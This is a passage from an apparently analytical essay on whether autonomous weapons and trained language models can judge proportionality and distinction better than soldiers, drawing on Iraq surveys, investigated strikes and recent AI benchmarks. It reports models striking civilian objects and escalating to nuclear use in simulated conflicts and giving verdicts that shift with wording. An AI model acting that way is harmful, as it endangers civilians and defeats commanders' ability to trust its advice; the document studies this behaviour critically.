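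The casualty threshold is an encoded rule, but it determines who decides on an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. A strike expected to kill three civilians to destroy one parked motorcycle is below the threshold but probably excessive, while a strike expected to kill 40 might be lawful if it stopped an attack on a city. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, uses the casualty value to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm, which gives researchers something they can measure. In the field, however, treating the number as a standard of acceptability could turn a rule about when to seek approval into permission to kill up to that number of civilians. Critics have made this charge about reported Israeli thresholds in Gaza.

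In the American procedure, software and tables estimate the harm, while a person estimates the advantage and judges whether the harm is excessive relative to it. Arkin's governor instead used a necessity table that fixed the outcome of that comparison in advance.

### Attempts to encode the comparison

Zurek and colleagues try to formalise the whole process that NATO commanders follow when selecting targets, and they extract the legal tests from it. Their system would first generate possible attacks, remove those aimed at unlawful targets, predict the results of the rest, and score each for military advantage and civilian welfare. It would then apply the legal tests and rank the attacks that passed. They want the tests written as explicit rules so that people can check them afterwards, but they would allow trained models to handle recognition and prediction. The same researchers, Kwik, Zurek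 and van Engers, discuss this mixed design in a position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*.

For proportionality, they use a coefficient, p, for the ratio at which harm becomes excessive, but they do not propose a value for it. The bridge calculation has the same form, with p set at one civilian death for every two soldiers saved. They say the main difficulty is producing the scores rather than balancing them, and they suggest either writing a formula for the scores or training a model on people's ratings. Suppose half the people rating the bridge agreed with the first officer and half with her colleague. A model that learned the average would value the advantage at 15 soldiers saved. It would therefore allow up to 7.5 civilian deaths and approve the attack, although half the raters thought the attack unlawful.

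Some of the formulas also change the law slightly. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the Protocol requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. The model's formula applies only if the advantages are equal, so it would not cover two bridges that scored 20 and 19.9. The model's separate test for minimising harm might still favour the safer bridge, but that test selects the attack with the most advantage per unit of harm. It would select an attack worth 100 points that killed four civilians (a score of 25) over one worth 60 points that killed three (a score of 20). An officer who needed only 60 points of advantage might think the law required him to choose the attack that killed three.

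The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) presents another weighting model, intended for software that supports military decisions. A commander who disagreed with the model's weights could ignore the software's advice, but an autonomous weapon would act on those weights.

Others try to avoid having the machine judge proportionality. *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) suggests that an army could use the weapons only where there are no civilians, have commanders judge the proportionality of particular strikes beforehand, or set in advance how much collateral damage destroying each type of enemy equipment would justify. The article argues that these methods would let autonomous weapons perform most key tasks in conventional warfare.

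The price tag is the most mechanical of the three and the least convincing. Stopping a tank that is leading an attack on a hospital is worth far more than stopping an identical tank that is waiting for spare parts. The value of destroying the bridge also depends on the situation. If the other two bridges are already down, destroying the third could save all 60 soldiers, but if they are still standing and nobody plans to attack them, the brigade will use one of those. Programmers could adjust the price for such facts, but each adjustment would bring back some of the judgement that the price was supposed to replace.

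The checkpoint rules take a stricter approach. If the system suspects that noncombatants are present, it must only observe and report, so it never has to decide how many civilian deaths are excessive. Programmers can nearly always make a difficult legal rule executable by forbidding more than the law does. But an enemy who knew the rule could protect himself by keeping a civilian nearby, and an army under attack might soon switch the rule off.

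Encoding the law exactly creates a different problem. In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines might obey the law better than people do. Like Leveringhaus, they value a person's freedom not to kill, and they point out that the law permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it. Perfectly compliant weapons might always use as much force as the law allowed. Zurek and colleagues' model would be open to this objection, since it ranks the attacks that pass its tests by military advantage. A commander could set stricter limits in advance, but would have to choose them before knowing which cases called for restraint.

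### Commanders have no formula either

It may seem unfair to demand a measure of excess from a machine when no commander has one. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* makes this objection, although its author opposes autonomous weapons. The personal essay, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published without endorsing, argues that commanders have little objective basis for deciding what is excessive, apart perhaps from examples and past court judgements, and that programmers could put those in a database. The only outside check on a commander's decision is that someone may later review it, and people could review a machine's decisions too. If they found the machine's choices reasonable at least as often as a human's, the machine might satisfy the rule.

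Much of this is persuasive. The two officers at the bridge reached opposite answers without either making a mistake, so their disagreement cannot show that a program would do worse. A program would also treat two identical strikes the same way, which two commanders might not.

The database is the weaker part of the reply, because courts have decided few cases on proportionality and opinion about what is excessive changes. The essay observes that people largely accepted high-altitude saturation bombing in the Second World War but found it far more controversial in Vietnam. Someone would have to decide whether the database should treat a raid from 1944 as an example to follow or to avoid. Review would also work differently. An investigator can ask an officer why she valued a bridge at ten soldiers, and she can defend the figure or admit that she was wrong. If a program produced the figure,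 the investigator would have to question whoever chose the weights, and that person may not have known about the bridge.

The reply also applies only to judgements that have no correct answer. Whether a man with a shovel was burying a bomb, or a man with his hands half raised was surrendering, is a question of fact. When a rule depends on such facts, the lack of a formula doesn't excuse mistakes by soldiers or machines, and investigators can sometimes find out how often each is wrong.

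## How well human soldiers judge

The best-known evidence on how well soldiers judge is an anonymous questionnaire. In late summer 2006, a team chartered by the US Army Surgeon General's office surveyed troops in Iraq at the request of the commanding general there. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the aim was to assess the troops' mental health and the care available to them. The Sun Journal reported that 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered. This was the first of the Army's annual surveys in Iraq to ask about ethics, and the answers to those questions appeared in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006).

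### What the troops admitted

Arkin cites this survey for his figure of one in ten troops mistreating civilians or their property, and for several findings about attitudes. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of all the troops thought that every noncombatant should be treated as an insurgent. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. More than a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do.

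Published versions of the results differ. Arkin's figures imply that 55 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, but *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44 per cent for the same survey. It also reports that 173 of the 1,320 soldiers had needlessly damaged private property. If that count is right, the estimate that one in ten respondents had damaged property or hit someone is too low, because 10 per cent of all 1,767 respondents is about 177 people, and only about four of them could be Marines. The Army may have adjusted one set of figures for rank and time in Iraq, as it did when it compared this survey with the next one.

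In its report on the following year's survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08*, the U.S. Army Medical Command (2008) acknowledged that nobody had validated the ethics questions. Local leaders and medical staff had chosen respondents from the soldiers available, mostly in front-line companies. The Army had no reason to think they chose unfairly, but the results do not represent all American soldiers in Iraq.

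Attitudes are also a poor guide to conduct. A Marine who says on a survey that he would not report a friend might still report him after seeing him shoot a child. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* went further, saying that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them or mistreated anyone. That is hard to believe when so many of them admitted mistreating people. But they mostly admitted to insulting or hitting people and damaging property, which shows little about how well they chose whom to shoot.

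Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans. It counted men who had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. This group included all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat. These percentages do not show how many men killed noncombatants, because they count witnesses together with killers, and many men can witness the same murder.

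### Ninety minutes of training

Arkin concludes that it seems unrealistic to expect normal people, even when trained, to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle. Warner and colleagues studied the effect of ethics training that an American general in Iraq ordered for everyone under his command after the 2007 survey showed no improvement. Officers and sergeants led small groups for 60 to 90 minutes, showing clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussing what their own soldiers should do in similar situations. The researchers compared anonymous answers from one brigade before the training with those from another random sample of the same brigade about three months afterwards.

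| Soldiers who said that they… | 2006 survey (1,320) | Brigade before training (397) | Brigade after training (421) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| had insulted or cursed noncombatants | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| had needlessly damaged private property | 13% | 14% | 5% |
| had needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 42% | 64% |

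The fall in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance, but the other changes in the brigade were not. The share of soldiers who had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond also fell, from 30 to 11 per cent.

There was no untrained brigade for comparison, and soldiers who had just been told what their leaders expected may have been more careful about what they admitted. The second survey took place 10 to 12 months into a 15-month deployment. The U.S. Army Medical Command had found that reported unethical behaviour tends to fall in the last four months anyway, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

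Still, the results suggest that the 2006 figures don't reflect a fixed human trait. Human Rights First blamed the attitudes towards torture on senior civilian leaders, who had urged commanders to "take the gloves off". If leaders can make soldiers' conduct worse, other leaders can probably improve it. Schieman points out that soldiers who break the law can nearly always understand what it requires of them, which may be why a discussion can help. A robot that behaved better than the untrained soldiers in this brigade might not have behaved better than the trained ones.

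One of the findings does support Arkin. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant. But when Warner and colleagues controlled for other factors, post-traumatic stress no longer predicted mistreatment, while the amount of combat a soldier had been through still did. An army can treat soldiers who are ill or send them home, but it can't fight a war without sending soldiers into combat unless machines take their place.

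### Three investigated mistakes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked properly. Its data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while men in the control room reported that it was descending. The investigators thought that stress and scenario fulfilment, the tendency to fit information to an expected scenario, had distorted what the men saw. But David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had followed the same aircraft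 and decided it was not a threat.

At Kunduz in October 2015, the crew of an American gunship was looking for a building that the Taliban had reportedly seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing, and nobody had loaded the list of protected sites onto the aircraft. Believing that someone had fired a missile at them, they moved further away, and from there the building's coordinates led their sensors to an open field. They then picked the nearest large building that fitted a description from the ground. It was the Doctors Without Borders hospital. When the aircraft moved back, its sensors pointed to the right building, but the crew trusted the description. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the list of protected sites but did not notice the match. The attack lasted about half an hour and killed 42 people. The US military's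 investigation blamed human error, made worse by fatigue and failures of procedure and equipment.

The third mistake happened in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. American forces had intelligence that the next attacker would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. They followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he was loading held water. A drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated for the Air Force, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that the video showed a child two minutes before the strike, but that a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to notice.

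In all three cases, people kept believing something after receiving evidence against it, which is one of the failings Arkin wants to eliminate. No-fire areas like those in Arkin's design could have protected the hospital at Kunduz, and a program on the Vincennes might have registered that the aircraft was climbing. It is much less clear that a program would have helped in Kabul. If its operators had set it to look for a white Corolla making suspicious stops, it would have found Ahmadi's. The people operating the drone were also in no danger from him, so fear for their own lives cannot explain the mistake, although they were afraid for the troops at the airport.

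These cases are famous because they went wrong. Military investigators rarely write long reports about a crew that recognised an airliner and carried on with their work, as Carlson did.

### How often misidentification kills civilians

A more systematic count would include ordinary mistakes. Renic and Schwarz cite research of this kind, which found that misidentification led to close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. For a New York Times investigation published in 2021, the journalist Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon had attributed only 4 per cent of the cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan's team visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

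The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether anyone investigates on the ground. If pilots and their commanders assess their own attacks from the air, they may never learn that the people they bombed as fighters were a family, and will record the attack as a success.

None of these percentages is an error rate. Suppose an army's attacks killed 80 civilians, and 40 of them died in 40 separate attacks because someone had misidentified them. The army misidentified its target in 4 per cent of its attacks if it made 1,000, but in 0.4 per cent if it made 10,000. Misidentification caused half of the civilian deaths in both cases, but a machine that misidentified 1 per cent of its targets would do better than the army only in the first.

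### People who refused

On 16 March 1968, Hugh Thompson was flying a small helicopter over My Lai while American soldiers killed the villagers. He landed between some of the soldiers and a group of villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his two crewmen to shoot the Americans if they opened fire on the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly the group out. His crew also rescued a child from a ditch full of bodies, and his report to his superiors helped stop the killing.

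Thompson threatened his own side because he recognised that the soldiers below him were committing murder. No rule about target selection required him to do so, and a program built to identify enemies would not have been designed to detect murder by its own side. But the case is also evidence against soldiers' judgement, because the few men on the ground who refused to shoot did not stop the others, who killed between 347 and 504 people. Thompson may have found it easier to judge what was happening because he belonged to a different unit and could see the whole scene from the air.

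The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) illustrates how rare refusal can be. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his nearly 500 men that they would have to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, and Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot eventually avoided it. Most of the men did not refuse, although they could have done so without serious punishment.

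Refusal can spread, however. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 out of 40 continued to the maximum. When two fellow volunteers, who were secretly working for Milgram, refused to go on, only 4 out of 40 continued to the maximum. Soldiers in combat may behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory, but the result suggests that when one soldier refuses, those beside him may refuse too.

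Other soldiers have declined to shoot people whom the law allowed them to kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected several examples from memoirs. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not fire at an enemy who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers, because the man no longer seemed to be a "Fascist", only a fellow creature. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, was looking through his rifle's telescopic sight when he saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, and the sergeant shot the German.

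Walzer does not think shooting these men would have been a crime. They were still enemy soldiers, whatever they were wearing, and each might have killed someone the next day. Leveringhaus values a person's ability to decline to kill because it allows this kind of mercy. Such mercy is also unreliable, as Graves's sergeant showed. A comparison that counted only unlawful killings would score Orwell and the sergeant the same.

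### Marshall's 15 per cent

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that on average only about 15 per cent of the American infantrymen in a Second World War battle fired at the enemy at all, even though most could have. If he was right, American infantrymen were normally reluctant to kill. Arkin repeats the figure without questioning it and attributes it to interviews with 400 men, although Marshall claimed to have interviewed about 400 infantry companies, which would be tens of thousands of men.

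Marshall's figure probably has no reliable basis. The military historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign that he had collected statistics on who fired. John Westover, an officer who accompanied him to many of the interviews in Europe, could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Marshall also gave different totals at different times for the number of companies he had interviewed. Many soldiers surely did hold their fire, whether from fear, confusion, lack of a visible target or unwillingness to kill, but nobody can determine the proportion from his work.

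Even if the claim were true, it would be hard for either side to use. Critics of autonomous weapons could argue that most soldiers hesitate to kill and that machines would remove this restraint. Arkin cites it as further evidence that people make poor fighters, along with a study which found that half of the F-86 fighter pilots in Korea never fired their guns. But a soldier who does not fire may be sparing an enemy or failing to protect a comrade, and a count of who fired does not show which.

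### What a fair comparison would need

Sparrow observes that Arkin makes a crucial move in the debate by making soldiers' performance the standard. Anyone who accepts that standard still has to measure soldiers and machines in the same way.

A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same task under the same conditions. Sparrow notes that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour, so a detector that detects rifles very well could still be very poor at identifying fighters. Testing it on recordings of uniformed troops would not reveal this. Comparing a robot with the latest sensors to a soldier with only his eyes would be just as misleading.

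Researchers would have to count errors per decision, including decisions not to fire. In a hypothetical force of 1,000, if 100 soldiers each hit one civilian during a tour, 10 per cent of the force has mistreated someone. But if every soldier dealt with 200 civilians, the force mistreated people in 100 of 200,000 encounters, or 0.05 per cent. The first figure is more useful for deciding how many soldiers to retrain, and the second for comparing soldiers with a machine that would deal with the same civilians.

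The test must also include unlawful orders. Giving both sides only lawful missions would not show what either would do at My Lai. On Browning's evidence, most people would probably fail. Arkin's governor might do better, since no order could make it shoot people its perceptual system had classed as civilians unless someone overrode it. But whoever gives the order may also control the software. An officer who wanted a village destroyed could have its inhabitants reclassified as combatants, and every machine would then carry out the order, whereas among 100 soldiers a dozen might refuse and one might report him.

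### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

Soldiers and machines with the same error rate would not be equally safe, because copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once. In a hypothetical example, an army has 100 checkpoints, and on the night of a village festival people near each one fire rifles into the air to celebrate. The guard at each checkpoint may mistake this for an attack and shoot back. If the guards are soldiers, each has an independent 2 per cent chance of making this mistake. If they are copies of one program, there is a 2 per cent chance that a flaw in the program makes all 100 shoot.

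| | 100 independent soldiers | 100 copies of one program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of errors | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no errors | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | about 1 in 29,000 | 2% |
| Chance of 100 errors | practically zero | 2% |

Suppose 100 soldiers are posted at 100 villages, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly shooting somebody on a given night. Suppose a program that replaces them has a 2 per cent chance of making that mistake at every village at once. The expected number of wrongful shootings is two in both cases. The program makes no mistakes on 98 per cent of nights, while there is an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) that at least one soldier will shoot somebody. But when the program fails, it shoots people at all 100 villages on the same night. An army that could bear a few separate tragedies, investigate them and pay compensation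 might not be able to bear that, and the war might become much worse because of it.

Real soldiers are less independent than those in the table. They hear the same rumours and get the same briefings, and at My Lai many of them joined in killing civilians. If there is a 1 per cent chance that headquarters wrongly warns all 100 checkpoints of an attack, and 90 soldiers would open fire as a result, the soldiers' worst case is nearly as bad as the program's. Copies of a program are also less alike in practice than in the table, because each has its own camera facing a different crowd, so a flaw might affect only some of them.

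A shared error is most dangerous when all the machines meet the same unusual situation before anyone notices the problem. If the festivals took place on different nights, the army could switch off every copy after the first wrongful shooting and correct the flaw everywhere at once, faster than it could correct 100 soldiers. An army could reduce the danger of a shared error by using several different programs or by introducing a new one at a few checkpoints first, though either step would sacrifice some of the uniformity that makes machines attractive.

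### Idealised soldiers and idealised machines

Heller and others who defend autonomous weapons accuse their critics of idealising human beings. They are partly right, because the mere presence of people guarantees very little. Anyone who says that a person must make every decision to kill should consider the men of Józefów as well as Thompson, and should admit that eight hours of human attention did not save Ahmadi's family.

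Advocates can idealise machines just as easily. In *The Future of War*, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) argue that only ethically programmed autonomous weapons should fight wars. They write that such weapons "will always perform duties accurately" under the most stressful conditions, provided that engineers have designed them optimally from the start. They say they are discussing whether the weapons are desirable, not whether anyone can build them. That question is legitimate, but their argument compares real soldiers with ideal machines. A critic could just as well compare existing robots with soldiers who are always calm, rested and kind.

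The second charge weakens the case for replacing soldiers more than the first does. The evidence of human failure refutes the claim that people can be trusted to show restraint, but most critics do not need that claim. They can accept all of the evidence and ask for evidence of how machines perform. The charge applies to writers who conclude directly from the survey in Iraq that machines should take over. It applies much less to Arkin, because he asks for proof that robots do better before armies use them.

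## Whether trained AI models supply the judgement that rules lack

Arkin hoped that robots following written rules would outperform soldiers. Most AI systems that researchers have tested on moral and legal questions since 2025 are instead trained models. If a model can learn to tell when a rule does not fit a situation, the argument about codifiability may apply only to an older kind of program.

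### An order on the night of the flood

Most of the tested systems are large language models. Engineers first train each model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the training software adjusts billions of numerical weights to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. Engineers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

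If someone gave a model the army's order about diggers and mentioned that the river had flooded, the model would probably answer that the army did not mean the order for such a night, even though nobody had listed floods as an exception. It has learned from writing in which people explain what orders are for and what farmers do when the water rises. A program that checks only distance and time can't recognise the exception, and McDowell doubted that any code could provide for every such case.

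But whoever described the scene had already decided that the flood was worth mentioning. A model controlling the roadside gun would have only camera images, and would have to notice that the dark patch beyond the road had grown. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Discerning What Matters* that existing tests of moral competence rely too much on ready-made scenarios that point out the morally relevant features. They propose scoring a model on whether it finds those features itself, weighs them, connects them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and recognises when it needs more information, as a soldier does when he keeps watching the digger because he isn't sure yet.

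### Written principles that the model interprets

Developers have also brought written rules back into training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model also compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its comparisons guide further training. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment trains a model to reason about the text of the company's safety policies before it answers. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a paper on how models refuse requests in conversations about mental health, points out that both methods still leave the model to make complex decisions about whether and how to comply.

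An army might train a model on the principle that it must hold fire if there is a reasonable chance that the target is a civilian. Arkin's ethical governor needed a number for this, such as a certainty of 0.95. The trained model does not, because training has already shaped how it responds to the words "reasonable chance". Officers could read the principle as easily as Arkin's constraints, but they would have to test the model on many cases to learn how much doubt makes it hold fire. If they disliked the results and reworded the principle, they would have to retrain and retest the model.

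### Agreement, sensitivity and understanding

A good score on a moral test might show only that a model's verdicts agree with people's. It might show that the model responds to morally relevant features, so that its verdict changes if the pipe is replaced with an artillery shell but not if the farmer's coat changes colour. Or it might show that the model understands why killing the farmer would be wrong.

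A model that agrees with officers' verdicts may not be sensitive to the reasons for them. If all the farmers in a set of test recordings happened to wear hats, a model that spared anyone in a hat could match the officers' verdicts perfectly and later shoot a farmer who wasn't wearing one.

Agreement is the easiest of the three to measure. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The paper uses a harder test, changing a few words in a scenario to change its meaning greatly and checking whether the model's rating moves as far as people's ratings do. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) instead changes details that should not matter and checks whether the model still picks out the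 same moral features, which avoids having to decide whether each answer is correct.

Understanding is much harder to test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. Someone who thinks understanding consists only of responding correctly to the right features, in both new and familiar cases, would accept a long enough record of good answers as proof. Purves and colleagues would not, because they think acting for a reason also requires an attitude towards that reason.

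### The same facts, told differently

A model sensitive to the right features should reach the same verdict however someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. They had one AI model rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that the conflict was intact in every one. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged who was at fault.

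Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. This is within the range of 4 to 13 per cent that changed when the models were asked the same question again. Telling the story from another point of view, for example in the third person, altered 24.3 per cent. The format of the question had an even larger effect. A model gave the same verdict in all three formats only 35.7 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from one format that allowed free answers, which another model sorted into categories. Two people who sorted a sample of these answers agreed on only 66 per cent of them.

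A patrol leader's account of a man at the roadside and a neutral log entry could contain the same facts. If a model recommended firing after reading one but not the other, whether the man lived would depend partly on who wrote the report.

Newer models may be more consistent than these four, but a consistent model can still judge badly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained with rewards for its own moral arguments. On ambiguous dilemmas, training reduced how often the model changed its verdict when the order of the options was reversed, from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent of cases. But when each party to a dispute told the story in turn, the trained model sided with the teller both times in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 per cent before training. Showing the original model four well-chosen examples worked better than training, lowering the two rates to 2.1 and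 26.8 per cent.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that a model may seem unaffected by paraphrase while its moral stance still depends on whether the wording is positive or negative. Such a model might answer yes both when asked whether the soldier should shoot the digger and when asked whether he should hold his fire.

None of this shows that models judge worse than soldiers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews evidence that people's moral judgements also shift with how an outcome is framed and how emotionally vivid a case is. A fair comparison would test soldiers on the same rewritten stories.

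### Reciting the law and applying it

Language models do well on questions about the text of the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. The best two scored 95.4 per cent and the weakest about 81, while guessing among the three options would have scored about 33.

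In one question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage, and the model must identify the main constraint on it. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule and the duty to take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, so the test measures agreement with the documents.

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight models would refuse prompts that explicitly violated the laws of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the 322 prompts, and that the best, including GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent. It also cautions that these violations were obvious and lacked the ambiguity or indirection of real attempts at misuse.

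GPT-4o was also one of three models that *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested in 90 simulated conflicts, where each model chose a country's actions over many turns. All three attacked civilian objects, which violates the principle of distinction. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as the conflicts went on, with the average casualty value of their strikes rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that refuses a plain request to bomb civilians may therefore still choose a civilian target during a campaign.

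*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing legal judgement. The researchers took 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of instances where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, in 31.0 per cent. Models that broke the law had usually failed to recognise that a constraint applied. The smallest ones often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status.

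The results for small models matter because a weapon that loses contact with its base can use only the model it carries. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to save memory reduced its compliance to 7.5 per cent. The compressed model still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision, while the researchers' limit was five seconds.

Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists for scoring the answers, including one for proportionality. Three of the nine AI models being tested then marked the answers against these checklists. Li and colleagues used checklists to keep the marking objective, but this meant measuring uncodified judgement against a code. A high score shows that a model identified the constraints the experts had in mind, which is some evidence of sensitivity. However, a model could lose marks for giving a good reason to depart from the checklist.

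Developers may know little about a model's legal and military judgement when they release it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that the safety tests AI companies use to decide whether to sell a model do not cover international law or military decision support.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Researchers use simulated crises to test whether a model stays restrained when the situation changes. In 2024, Rivera and co-authors reported that most of the language models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons.

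In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Eight of them conceded something to the opponent, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield, featured in 95 per cent of the games.

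GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features. GPT-5.2 launched full nuclear war in two games, but both times it had chosen a less severe action that a random accident built into the simulation then escalated. Gemini once chose full nuclear war deliberately.

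In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". This is the language of distinction, which may have affected the model's choice of targets but did not stop it from using nuclear weapons.

The games themselves encouraged aggression. The models played rival leaders, one of whom was inclined to take risks, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that convincingly plays a ruthless leader would not necessarily give ruthless advice.

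Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as advisers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave each model 151 multiple-choice scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. They varied the country that the model was advising and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, although recommendations to threaten their use were much more common. GPT-5.2, one of the eight, almost never recommended using nuclear weapons here, but it had used them in all of Payne's games with a deadline, so an army that had seen only one of these studies could have badly misjudged the model.

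The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. All five answers to a prompt agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often. Models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

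Jensen and his co-authors had no correct answers or human experts' answers to compare with the models' responses. Their study measures what models tend to recommend and how consistently they do so, but it cannot show whether the recommendations were wise.

### What an army could know about a trained model

The best results in *WARBENCH* could be used to answer the objection that good judgement can't be codified. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised about 90 per cent of the legal constraints in the 136 scenarios without a complete code for them. On this argument, McDowell may be right that no code captures what a good judge knows, but engineers don't need one to train a machine. The remaining mistakes are then an engineering problem, and the large gap between the strongest and weakest models suggests that engineers can reduce them.

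The opposite view is that training replaces rules that engineers could check exhaustively, such as Arkin's constraints, with behaviour they can test only by trying cases and counting mistakes. Suppose they show a model recordings of 3,000 farmers and it mistakes none of them for a bomber. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of doing so (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so they can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. To show in the same way that the rate is no more than 1 in 21,000, the standard the roadside gun needed in the earlier example, they would need recordings of about 63,000 farmers and no mistakes.

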